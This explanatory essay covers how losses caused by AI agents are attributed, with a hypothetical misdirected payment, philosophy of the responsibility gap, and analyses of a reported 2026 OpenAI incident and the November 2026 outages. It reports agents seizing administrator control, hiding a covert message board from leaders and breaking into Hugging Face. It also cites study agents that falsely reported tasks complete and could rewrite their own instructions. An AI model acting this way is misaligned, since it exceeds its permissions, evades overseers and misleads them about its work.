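# Plausible deniability and non-attribution in economic harm caused by AI agents

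## What it means to attribute a loss to an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, accounts or other software, without a person approving each step. Companies already sell agents that write code, serve customers and process paperwork. An agent with access to money can lose it. Whoever bears the loss then needs to attribute it, which means establishing, to a stated standard of proof, what caused the harm and who is answerable for it. Economic harm here means loss of money, output, data or service, whether or not anyone is injured or any object is broken.

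Suppose a manufacturer has an AI purchasing agent that matches invoices to orders and pays suppliers through the company's bank. One night the agent pays $300,000 to the wrong supplier, and the right supplier goes unpaid. In the morning the accounts staff find a single ledger entry, a failed reconciliation, which means only that the accounting software could not match a payment to an order. Lawyers would class the loss as pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property.

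### Five questions about one payment

The example assumes that an agent sent the money, but the accounts staff do not know this, and at least four explanations fit the entry they see. There may have been a technical fault, meaning a failure of hardware, software or configuration that no person or agent caused by pursuing a goal, such as a database update that moved every account number down one row. A clerk may have mistyped the supplier's details. An outsider may have used a stolen login. Or the agent may have found two suppliers with similar names and picked one to clear an overdue order. These explanations can overlap, since a forged invoice that fools the agent is both an attack and an agent's action.

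Sorting this out is only the start. A full account of the loss has to answer five questions:

1. What kind of event was it: a fault, a human error, an attack or an agent's action?
2. Which system acted?
3. Who operated that system?
4. Did anyone intend the loss, or should anyone have foreseen it?
5. Who must pay?

In familiar accidents, answering one of these questions tends to answer the others, but with AI agents it can leave the others unanswered. If investigators rule out a fault, a clerk and a thief, and conclude that an agent made the payment, the company may have three agents with payment rights, all using the same login. Or it may have an "orchestrator", an agent that assigns parts of the job to other agents. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that a human overseer may then deal only with the orchestrator, while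 the exchanges below it start without human involvement.

Identifying the system does not identify its operator, the person or organisation that deploys an agent and on whose behalf it acts. The purchasing agent could belong to the company or to an outside firm that keeps its books. Some agents may have no operator that anyone can find. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, expect cases where an agent keeps running after its owner has died, or where anonymous shell companies hide who controls it.

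Nor does the operator's name settle whether the operator was at fault. A company that tested the agent for months and capped its payments is in a different position from one that had seen two earlier payments go astray and did nothing, although "who operated it?" has the same answer for both. (The legal tests of fault are a separate matter.)

A party can owe compensation for a loss without being at fault or directly causing it. Gabison and Xian explain that US courts usually apply strict liability to defective products, regardless of how careful the manufacturer was, and that an employer can owe compensation for an employee's wrong because of the relationship between them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) observes that a society may hold a party accountable because of its wealth or its place in a hierarchy, even if that party did not directly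 cause the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against treating the question of who must compensate as the whole of responsibility. If an insurer refunds the 300,000 dollars the next day, the company still cannot tell whether the same thing will happen again that night.

### What each party can see

Several organisations stand behind the purchasing agent, and each holds a part of the evidence. Besides the operator there is the model provider, the company that develops or hosts the model on which the agent runs. Between the two there is often an agent provider, a software firm that builds the agent and sells it. Tool suppliers provide the services through which the agent acts, here the bank's payment interface and a commercial database of suppliers. A typical division of the evidence would look like this:

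| Party | Likely to see | Unlikely to see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (the manufacturing company) | Its own ledger, the instructions and permissions it gave | The agent's intermediate steps, if these sit on the agent provider's servers |
| Agent provider | The sequence of steps, if it keeps them | Whether the supplier was the right one |
| Model provider | The text that went into the model and came out | Whether the bank carried out the payment |
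| Tool supplier (the bank) | The request, its time and the login behind it | Why the request came, and whether a person or an agent sent it |

The gaps are wider when an operator runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines, because no outside model provider has a copy of the session.

An action log, a time-stamped record of what an agent received, decided and did, would connect much of this. An agent identifier, a credential that links actions to a particular agent and its operator, would give the bank more information than a shared login does. If the agent belongs to a stranger, the injured party may try a canary, a distinctive signal placed in content the agent will read so that the model provider can later find the matching session in its logs.

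An agent's own account is a poor substitute for other evidence of what it did. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave a group of agents email accounts, lasting memory, a chat server and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines, and had twenty researchers probe and attack them for two weeks. In several of the eleven case studies, agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent, in a dispute about keeping something confidential, had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. The agents could also edit every file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions, so an agent whose conduct is in dispute could have changed any record kept there.

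The researchers were looking for failures, so their study doesn't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. Most of what the agents did began with some human intervention, even where the set-up allowed them to act on a schedule, which makes it harder to separate human error from an agent's action.

### Deniability, sought and unsought

The idea of plausible deniability comes from US covert-action policy. On 18 June 1948 the National Security Council issued directive 10/2, which defined covert activities as those planned and carried out so that the government's responsibility was not evident to unauthorised persons, and so that "if uncovered the US Government can plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them". The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs* reproduces this definition. The later, more familiar wording appears in the Church Committee's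 *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation*, from the Senate's 1970s inquiry into the intelligence agencies, which describes covert action as activity concealed so that the sponsoring nation can plausibly deny responsibility.

Deniability in this sense goes further than secrecy, because the directive was meant to leave the government with a defence even after somebody discovered the operation. The purchasing company is also at the stage after discovery, since everyone knows the money is gone and the dispute is over who caused the loss.

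For AI agents, plausible deniability means that a party can deny responsibility and the available evidence does not refute the denial. This is broader than the 1948 idea in two ways. First, the denial may be true. Without logs, the company cannot prove that the software firm is guilty, but an innocent firm cannot prove its innocence either. Second, nobody needs to have planned it. Suppose the software firm deletes its logs after a week to save on storage, the company gave all its agents one login because this was quicker to set up, and the bank records only the login. None of them was thinking about a dispute, but each can now claim that the mistake happened elsewhere.

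Another company might put itself in the same position on purpose, by telling the agent to clear the backlog however it can and switching the log off. After the loss, the two companies would be missing much the same records. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to look at what people did beforehand, such as whether anyone warned the managers about the missing log and how the managers responded.

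Three other terms are easily confused. Non-attribution occurs when investigators establish no cause or no answerable party. Misattribution occurs when they name the wrong cause or the wrong party, such as the clerk who last opened the supplier's record. Honest ignorance concerns what a party knows. For example, the finance director may have no idea why the payment went out and may say so truthfully.

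Plausible deniability makes non-attribution more likely, but either can occur without the other. A software firm may plausibly deny causing a loss until a bank produces a record that refutes it. A company may also accept a loss and deny nothing, and still nobody learns the cause. Cooper and colleagues describe harms for which no one takes responsibility, sometimes because people are puzzled and sometimes because they are deliberately avoiding it. The victim gets no answer in either case, so ignorance and evasion are hard to tell apart.

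### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers would say that investigators with perfect evidence can still fail to find a culprit, because none exists. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and choosing freely among alternatives. This condition works well for ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave and passes control to the user through the operating manual. The user is then responsible for the results as long as the machine behaves as specified. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, Matthias holds the manufacturer responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

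He argued that learning machines disrupt this arrangement because they change their own rules after they leave the factory. A programmer can read a conventional program line by line, but she has to test a neural network to infer what it has learned. A system that learns by trial and error while in service has to make errors to improve. A software agent also acts out of its maker's sight, so the maker may not hear of a fault until much later.

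In one of Matthias's examples, an adaptive lift in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which causes considerable financial damage. The manufacturer answers that the lift had adjusted its own parameters to the building's traffic, so nobody could have predicted or prevented the wait. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible if nobody had sufficient control. He calls this the responsibility gap.

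The purchasing agent fits the argument only loosely, because it generally runs on a model that stays fixed while in use and so does not learn in quite the sense Matthias meant. But it can be unpredictable for other reasons. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could rewrite their own instructions and memory, and Gabison and Xian list, among the known defects of language models, that the same prompt can produce different behaviour on different trials. The company can probably claim credibly that it did not foresee this payment.

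The standard reply is that somebody chose to deploy the system. The company knew it was giving a fallible system the power to send 300,000 dollars without a second signature, even though it did not know that the agent would pay that supplier on that night. Gabison and Xian make the legal version of this argument, that whoever delegates a task can be negligent in selecting or supervising the agent, and that the supervision required depends on the risk. An agent that draws up plans for a public library and orders the materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday.

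Matthias anticipated part of the reply. He accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers, but called this a different point. He also thought that statistical assurances were no help, because any one lift can still make an error even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance. An error rate is enough to make a spending limit an obvious precaution, even though he is right that we can't tell from it which payment will go wrong. The company controlled whether to set a limit throughout.

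This exchange concerns whether anyone should have foreseen the loss. Matthias treated moral and legal responsibility mostly together, so he extended his conclusion to liability, but that step looks weaker. A rule that makes the deployer pay regardless of fault does not depend on control over the agent. Matthias himself noted that when an accident is nobody's fault, society spreads the cost through taxation and insurance. If a careful operator took every reasonable precaution and the agent still paid the wrong supplier, there may well be nobody to blame, but the loss can still be compensated.

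Leibo and colleagues extend the term "responsibility gap" to agents whose owners nobody can identify, and suggest that the law might then act against the agent itself, much as a court can arrest a ship whose owner is out of reach. This use of the term conflates having nobody to blame with not knowing who is to blame. Somebody still deployed the agent, and may have been fully to blame.

### Many hands

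Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, identified a different obstacle, the problem of many hands, in which people do have control but each has only part of it. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, describe the four levels at which she saw the problem arise. Companies produce software without any one person making all the decisions; separate groups of engineers write separate modules, often on top of outsiders' code; the finished system depends on other systems; and the hardware may also be at fault. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning adds another layer, because developers now build on pre-trained models that are themselves the work of many people.

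In the example, the finance department set the payment limit and the IT department issued the login. The software firm wrote the rule for matching names, the model provider trained the model that applied the rule, and a data company delivered a list with two nearly identical supplier names. Each party can truthfully say that its own contribution would not have caused the loss on its own.

Identifying which system acted and whose conduct contributed is largely a problem of evidence. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can address. A complete action log might show whether the wrong name came from the list, the matching rule or the model. Such a log would not refute Matthias, who could accept everything in it and still hold that nobody controlled the choice.

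The reply about deployment has less force here, because several departments and firms each handled part of the deployment. It can still be used to identify the company as the operator, but not to determine how much of the fault lies with the data supplier. Gabison and Xian write that when courts cannot disentangle the causes, they fall back on joint and several liability, which lets the victim sue any one party for the full loss. The victim may then be compensated even if the causal question remains unresolved.

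Nissenbaum named three more barriers to accountability. The first is treating errors as "bugs" that all software has, which can lead people to accept a loss as unavoidable. Calling the error a "failed reconciliation" can have the same effect. Cooper and colleagues think this excuse has become more plausible with machine learning, where some rate of error is part of the method. The second barrier is blaming the computer, which confuses the system that acted with the people who should have foreseen the result. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The third, which she called ownership without liability, affects who pays for the loss. Software firms keep the rights to their products but use the terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what the products do.

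## Telling an agent's action from a technical fault

Somebody has to suspect an agent before the manufacturer can ask which one paid the wrong supplier. If the accounts staff record the failed reconciliation as a technical fault, nobody will look for an agent. Staff can also make the opposite mistake and blame an agent for a database fault. They may then spend weeks examining the wrong system while the database keeps misdirecting payments.

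Two episodes in 2026 show how hard it is to tell an agent's action from a technical fault. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing overloaded an internal service until it went down, and the company's leaders missed the significance of what their staff found. In November, a run of outages at American companies and agencies led many people, including a cabinet member, to suspect hackers or AI. The outage that grounded the country's flights turned out to have started with a router in Arkansas.

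### Why the two look alike

People first notice an effect, such as an unresponsive service, an overloaded server or a missing payment, and either an agent or a technical fault can cause it. Ordinary network equipment can malfunction and send requests faster than anyone could type, so a flood of requests at that speed doesn't show that a machine was pursuing a goal. In *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights*, Bohrer and D'Innocenzio quote Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy on the air traffic outage of 13 November 2026, when a router sent the network "over 1,000 connection attempts every 4 to 5 seconds".

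Engineers with full access to their own systems can need time to identify the cause of a failure. When Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November, the company took about three hours to determine that the main problem was the number of dead servers rather than a spike in traffic, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

Next, responders look at who was logged in. An outside attacker usually has to break in or steal a login, and either may set off an alarm. An agent that works for the company already has a valid credential, such as a password or key, so the record shows an authorised request from an authorised account. If several agents share a credential, the login alone doesn't show which of them acted. OpenAI deliberately gave many of its test agents the same login to one internal service, and the agents used it to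 leave messages for each other without exploiting any flaw. Shapira and colleagues found that an agent's own reports may not help either.

Responders also have to restore service before they look for a cause, as when a hospital has no email or a bank cannot process payments. The repair can destroy evidence, because a restart clears a server's working memory and a rebuild replaces files that somebody or something may have altered. Microsoft's engineers restarted each failed server before and after patching it, but they knew the cause by the time they patched. A team that restarted its servers before copying their state could erase the only trace of an agent's session.

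Finally, past disruptions suggest that a responder who suspects a technical fault or human error before an agent will usually be right. FOX 5 Atlanta's *What happened the last time the FAA grounded all departing flights* (2026) attributes earlier stoppages in American aviation to a severed cable in New Jersey, a connectivity failure at an airline, staff shortages and a smell of gas in a control tower. The nationwide stoppage of 2023 raised fears of a cyberattack until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that contract workers had deleted critical files, according to TPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*.

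Officials who begin by asking whether an outage was a cyberattack can also overlook an agent as the cause. After an outage at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, the Treasury and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, called banks within minutes to check that the trouble was contained and was not a cyber incident, according to an unnamed person in HeadTopics' *Rapid Software Patching Behind Tech Outages, Bank Regulators Investigate JPMorgan Incident*. In ordinary use, a cyberattack means a hostile act, usually by an outsider. The term doesn't cover a company's own agent doing its assigned job badly with a valid login, so a statement that there is no evidence of a cyberattack can be true even when an agent caused the loss.

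### How much a warning sign proves

Investigators look for markers, features of an event that are more common when an agent caused it. The strength of a marker as evidence depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all outages that agents cause. The numbers below are invented to show the reasoning.

Suppose a company has had 1,000 outages and agents caused 20 of them, a base rate of 2 per cent. One marker, a burst of rapid requests from a single login, appears in 80 per cent of the outages that agents caused and 10 per cent of the others. Another, an administrator account that nobody at the company remembers creating, appears in 50 per cent of the outages that agents caused and 1 per cent of the others.

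| | Agent caused it | Something else caused it | Share that agents caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outages | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Outages with the burst | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Outages with the burst and the unknown account | 8 | about 1 | 89% |

Of the 114 outages that show the burst, 98 have a cause other than an agent, so an investigator who blamed an agent whenever she saw a burst would be wrong about six times out of seven. The burst is eight times as common in agent cases, but outages with other causes are far more numerous.

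Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same result. It is easiest to apply with odds, which start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, for an agent. Each marker multiplies the odds by the ratio of its frequency in agent cases to its frequency in faults, which is 80/10 = 8 for the burst and 50/1 = 50 for the unknown account. The odds become 8 to 49 after the burst, a probability of 14 per cent, and 400 to 49 after both, a probability of 89 per cent. The unknown account is the stronger evidence, even though it is absent from half the agent cases, because faults rarely produce it. Investigators should therefore prefer signs that a fault is unlikely to produce.

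The absence of a marker does not rule out an agent's action. Four of the 20 agent cases show no burst, so a company that investigates only bursts will miss a fifth of them.

The 89 per cent figure also depends on the two markers being independent, meaning that a fault with a burst is no more likely than any other fault to come with an unknown account. This can easily be untrue, since a faulty maintenance script might both create temporary administrator accounts and flood the network. If the unknown account appeared in 20 per cent of the faults that show a burst, about 20 faults and 8 agent cases would show both markers, and the probability of an agent would fall to 29 per cent.

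A larger difficulty is that the base rate comes from the company's own files. If staff had wrongly filed half of the agent cases as faults, the recorded base rate would be 1 per cent, and an investigator who saw the burst would calculate 7.5 per cent instead of 14. She would have less reason to open an inquiry, and without one the case would be filed as another fault. Both markers together would still give about 80 per cent, so the misfiling matters most when the evidence is weak. If staff had instead wrongly filed 20 faults as agent cases, the recorded rate would double to 4 per cent and the burst alone would appear to give 25 per cent.

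The right base rate also varies between systems. In a system where agents cause half of all outages, the burst alone would justify 89 per cent confidence that an agent was responsible. A company that has just given agents administrator rights can't estimate the rate from files that predate the change.

### OpenAI's outage of July 2026

There was good reason to expect agents to cause trouble in OpenAI's research environment. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents worked in an isolated environment. To let them install software without contacting the public internet, OpenAI hosted its own copy of Artifactory, a program from the firm JFrog that stores software packages.

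On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to a port sweep, a scan that tries many network connections to see which get a response. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run. They saw that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

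The agents continued, and by then they had administrator access to Artifactory. Late on 4 July, the volume of their activity made the service unavailable. A technical fault would have given the same signal, an overloaded server that had stopped responding. Responders began working on the outage the next day, after another alert. While restoring the service, they noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. They found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories, plugins that could run commands, and changes to the configuration. Together these showed that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control.

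OpenAI's staff connected the June alert to agents while investigating it, and they identified the July compromise the day after the outage. They therefore did not mistake the agents' actions for a glitch. They also kept the evidence by taking the old service offline and preserving its storage before a rebuilt one came online early on 6 July.

The failure came after the classification. OpenAI writes that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Yet the on-call staff had described the message board on 27 June, and another internal team had seen an agent using one around 26 May. This information evidently had not reached the people who needed it.

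That gap affected OpenAI's response. The company withdrew the shared login from new research work, blocked the vulnerable part of Artifactory and told JFrog about the flaw. These were sensible measures against an intruder exploiting a security flaw, but they did less to address agents that had learned to pass discoveries from one test run to another. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, agents reached the public internet on 8 July, and the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, followed within days.

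Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says, more gently, that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios's account seems fair for 27 June, when staff could see the agents, the message board and the network activity. It is less clearly fair for 5 July, because the responders treated the event as serious and took measures that were reasonable given how the leaders understood the compromise.

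Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the events are presented. The company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the models' behaviour. The July outage caused little direct economic harm. An internal service was lost for a time and had to be rebuilt.

The case is instructive because the conditions were so favourable. OpenAI was the operator, the model provider and the host of the tool, so it held nearly all the evidence that the purchasing company would have to collect from a software firm, a model provider and a bank. It also knew that agents were active and trying to break into systems. A manufacturer with an overloaded payment server would have none of these advantages, and it might well restart the server without investigating further.

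### Five outages in six days

The November outages began on the afternoon of Thursday 12 November, when Microsoft's email service and the products that depend on it went down worldwide for 23 hours and 50 minutes. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) cites the consultancy Anderson Economic Group's estimate of about $7 billion in losses. On Friday the FAA halted departures nationwide for about four hours. On Monday 16 November a failure at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments, including transfers to and from customers of other banks. On Tuesday Apple's App Store and many of its internal systems went down, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had trouble with a classified network.

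People had some reason to suspect AI, because three days before the flights stopped, the FAA had announced the nationwide expansion of SMART, an AI tool that helps manage air traffic. KPBS's *Flights halted at airports across US* (2026) reports that journalists asked Duffy about a connection that Friday, and that he said officials still had to find out what had happened. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told reporters that officials were looking for links between the tool and the stoppage, according to AviationPros' *FAA Issues Nationwide Ground Stop*. The link was worth checking, but the timing alone was weak evidence, like the burst in the calculation, because an agency modernising its equipment will nearly always have introduced something new in the week before a failure.

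Asianet Newsable's *Why Are US Banks Reporting Outages?* (2026) quotes small investors on the forum Stocktwits. One found the coincidence weird, while another complained that AI had become a bogeyman blamed for every glitch.

Mullin encouraged both views in one interview. On Fox News on the evening of 16 November he said "I believe that it's the SI", meaning "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. His source was a contact in the technology industry, whom he would not name, with a theory that programs which write code and repair themselves could overwhelm systems that can't keep up. In the same interview Mullin said he was 98 per cent certain that the country was not seeing a cyberattack, and he called the incidents "all individually unrelated". Both statements are in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

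Both statements can be true, since AI-written code could break several systems separately without an attacker. But the statement about AI rests on one unnamed person's theory of what could happen, and it doesn't identify any code, agent or system that failed. Gary Marcus, an AI critic and emeritus professor at New York University, told Lichtenberg that he had the same intuition as Mullin's contact. He also doubted that the companies were being fully candid or had fully investigated. His doubt is reasonable, because most of the early explanations came from the organisations that had failed. It justifies leaving the cause open but isn't evidence for any particular cause.

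Others, including Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, relied on the clustering of the outages. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that Schumer called them too coincidental to be business as usual and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge that assumption. The figures in Walker's *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026) support him only in part. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about failing services, received nearly 6 million American reports in the seven days to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year. However, one failure at a company as large as Microsoft can generate a great many complaints. There had been three major outages over the preceding 30 days, compared with a typical five. Unrelated outages can produce roughly this pattern of a busy week and a fairly quiet month by chance.

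### What each organisation said

Microsoft gave the fullest technical account of its own failure. In July it had sent out a fix for its gateway servers, which direct traffic to its online services. The fix contained a defect that caused no trouble for more than three months. Microsoft's load tests had missed it because they concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the problem was worse on newer machines with more cores. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) describes two further conditions that exposed the defect. Traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved onto the gateway that also handled email, and nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was out of service. As servers stopped responding, their connections moved to others, which overloaded in turn.

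Microsoft told the public early on that the failure was "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI", and CityNews' *Apple joins a parade of technology hiccups in recent days* (2026) reports that by Friday the company had specifically excluded AI agents. Its first public explanation, which attributed the outage to an earlier capacity upgrade and a recent network change, was vaguer than the later one. According to El Cronista, Microsoft's later post-incident report also ruled out the use of AI tools. Outsiders need not take Microsoft's account on trust indefinitely, but it is detailed, and the sequence of an old defect, shifted traffic and missing capacity is enough to explain the failure without an agent.

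JPMorgan Chase said much less. It blamed a software bug in hardware systems on its own premises and found no evidence that the problem was "cyber-related". According to Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*, the bank called it an isolated incident caused only by a bug. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* adds that an FBI official, speaking to Fox Business, traced the problem to a software release that the bank had rolled out earlier the same day. The official's account fits the bank's, because new releases often introduce bugs. It does not establish who or what wrote the release, or why the bank rolled it out that Monday.

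Apple said an internal update caused its outage and denied a cyberattack. The outage kept many employees from working for several hours and disrupted sales and repairs in Apple's stores, according to The Straits Times' *Apple works to fix systems after update caused internal, retail and iCloud*. Business Today's *Apple says internal software update caused global outage, rules out cyberattack claims* reports that Apple gave no further details about the update or the technical problem.

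The NSA described a temporary deterioration of service during scheduled maintenance. In a television interview, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, linked the trouble to work on patching a flaw in PHP, open-source software that runs many websites. Two unnamed people told a trade publication that his remarks were generally accurate, but The Vanguard USA also reports that it remained unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw.

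### The router in El Dorado

Of the five outages, the FAA's has had the most public scrutiny, and the first findings suggested an equipment fault. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* reports that investigators had identified two possible sources of the flood of data, a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio communications site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and that the network stabilised after engineers isolated both. This is better evidence than a denial because it shows what changed when engineers removed the suspected cause, but it does not show whether one site or both were responsible.

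FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress a fuller account on 1 December. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado on 21 October, and returned on 13 November. He did not know that the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through", which caused a cascade on a backup copper line that flooded the network with signals. Radar feeds and radio communications became unreliable at the regional centres that direct aircraft between airports. Airlines cancelled more than 16,000 flights, according to Gulf News' *FAA chief reveals how a technical failure in rural Arkansas disrupted US*.

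The day before the hearing, L3Harris put more emphasis on an incompatibility between two types of router, which it said a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. It said it had asked the router's manufacturer to modify the software. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports both this version and the FAA's, and calls the FAA's analysis preliminary and still under evaluation, whereas Gulf News reports that Bedford called it complete. How much blame belongs to the technician, the contractor and the manufacturer is therefore unsettled. In both versions, router work set off a flood of messages, and neither version gives AI or SMART any part in the failure.

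It took nearly three weeks to get this far, even with a physical site to inspect and Congress asking questions. On the first afternoon, officials could honestly have said little more than that the centres had lost communications and nobody yet knew why.

### Patches for flaws that AI had found

AI may have contributed to the outages without any agent misbehaving. AI models have become very good at finding security flaws, so organisations hurry to repair the flaws before attackers can find them with similar models, and a hurried patch can break the system it was meant to protect. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has promoted this explanation and says he does not believe AI agents ran amok. WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026) reports that he had spoken to experts at JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA.

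There is good evidence of this pressure. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year before, according to a count by the security firm Qualys that HeadTopics cites. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully.

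The evidence that this pressure caused particular outages is thinner. A spokesperson for Warner told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the outages at the NSA and the banks. Warner called his assessment preliminary, and IANS points out that his statement named no affected systems and disclosed no technical findings. Bank executives and the NSA reportedly gave Congress the same explanation privately, but *Банковские руководители и АНБ представили в Конгрессе объяснение массовых сбоев* (2026), a Russian-language account, attributes this to three unnamed people.

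The private explanation is consistent with the public ones. A bank can install a security patch as a software release, the patch can contain a bug, and an agency can schedule the same work as maintenance. "Software bug" and "rushed patch" may describe one event at different levels of detail or two different events, and a reader of the public statements can't tell which.

Outside experts disagreed about the cause. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in a report carried by WSB Radio, that she was fairly confident in the patching explanation but that there was no conclusive proof. Vasant Dhar of New York University, interviewed for the same report, thought nobody had fully explained anything. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, rejected the AI link and told Walker that the outages were cascading failures of a kind that is decades old. Her description fits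 Microsoft and the FAA well, but it is less decisive for the others because how a failure spreads doesn't show what started it.

The figures on patching serve as a base rate. When organisations install many times more patches, patches will probably cause a larger share of outages, so it becomes reasonable to suspect a patch. To confirm that a patch caused a particular outage, an investigator still needs the organisation's record of what it changed, when and why.

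### Four degrees of AI involvement

People who said AI was behind the outages were making several different claims. Mullin's contact meant programs that write and repair code, while Warner meant people installing patches. One can distinguish the claims by tracing the causes back from the failure to see where AI first enters.

1. **An agent acted.** The agent itself took the step that caused the harm. An action log could show this.
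2. **AI-written code failed.** A model wrote software, people put it into service, and it later broke. The evidence would be in the software's version history, provided that somebody recorded which parts a model had written.
3. **People rushed out patches for flaws that AI had found.** AI explains why the change happened when it did, but people made the change and decided how much to test it. The repair record would have to show who or what found the flaw.
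4. **No AI was involved.** To establish this, an investigator needs a sufficient explanation that leaves AI out, because a mere lack of evidence for the other three is also what missing records would produce.

The line between an agent's action and a failure of AI-written code is not always clear. An agent that writes a change and installs it without approval has acted. If an engineer glances at the change and approves it, a resulting fault is closer to a failure of AI-written code, although the approval may have been a formality. Amazon's dispute over its coding tool Kiro also concerns how to divide responsibility for a failure between a tool and its users.

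Rushed patching is the degree of AI involvement at which AI caused the outage in the weakest sense. Without AI, nobody might have found the flaw that month, so the outage might not have happened then. But the model worked correctly when it found a real flaw. Amit Shah, the head of the software company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems the patch will affect, which he called a failure of implementation. Steinhauer disagreed with that label. He compared the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. On either view, an investigator should question the people who could have tested longer or installed fewer patches at once, rather than look for a rogue agent.

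| Outage | On the record | Still open, or from unnamed sources | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 4 July | Agents' activity overloaded the service | Why earlier warnings did not reach the leaders | An agent acted |
| Microsoft, 12–13 November | Defect from July, shifted traffic, reduced capacity | Independent confirmation of the company's account | No AI, on Microsoft's word |
| FAA, 13 November | Router installation flooded the network | How to divide the blame between installation and equipment | No AI |
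| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug | Whether the release was a security patch, and who wrote it | Cannot be placed |
| Apple, 17 November | Internal update | What the update was for, and why it failed | Cannot be placed |
| NSA, 17 November | Maintenance; Clayton adds a PHP patch | Whether AI found the PHP flaw | Cannot be placed between rushed patching and no AI |

Only OpenAI's outage can clearly be classified as an agent's action. The FAA case has the firmest classification of the November cases, because the contractor and the agency describe much the same physical event even though they disagree about blame. The classification of the Microsoft case rests on Microsoft's own report. The July fix repaired an earlier problem. If an AI tool had found that problem, one could argue for a distant connection, but the defect then went unnoticed for months, and hurried patching would explain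 little.

The JPMorgan Chase outage is the hardest to leave unclassified, because Warner's spokesperson did link the banking outages to patches. If the FBI official is right about the release, a few lines in the bank's change records could probably settle the matter by showing what that Monday's release was for, who or what wrote it, and, if it repaired a flaw, how the bank learned of the flaw. One of the unnamed people in HeadTopics said the Comptroller's office plans to check whether what the bank told it was correct. The federal Cyber Safety Review Board might have asked the same questions about all five outages, but it has no members.

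## Tracing an agent to the organisation that runs it

Once investigators know that an agent caused a loss, they still have to find out who runs it. The manufacturer with the missing $300,000 at least knows which agents had access to its bank. If the agent belongs to a stranger, the victim has only the traces left on its own systems. In July 2026 Hugging Face worked out within days that an AI agent had broken into its servers, but it learned whose agent it was only when OpenAI got in touch about what looked like a separate problem.

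### What the victim sees and what the provider sees

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defines agent attribution as determining, from an observed interaction, which operator deployed the agent. One of its examples is a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service. A travel agency's agent, for instance, might send an airline's booking server so many requests that the server crashes.

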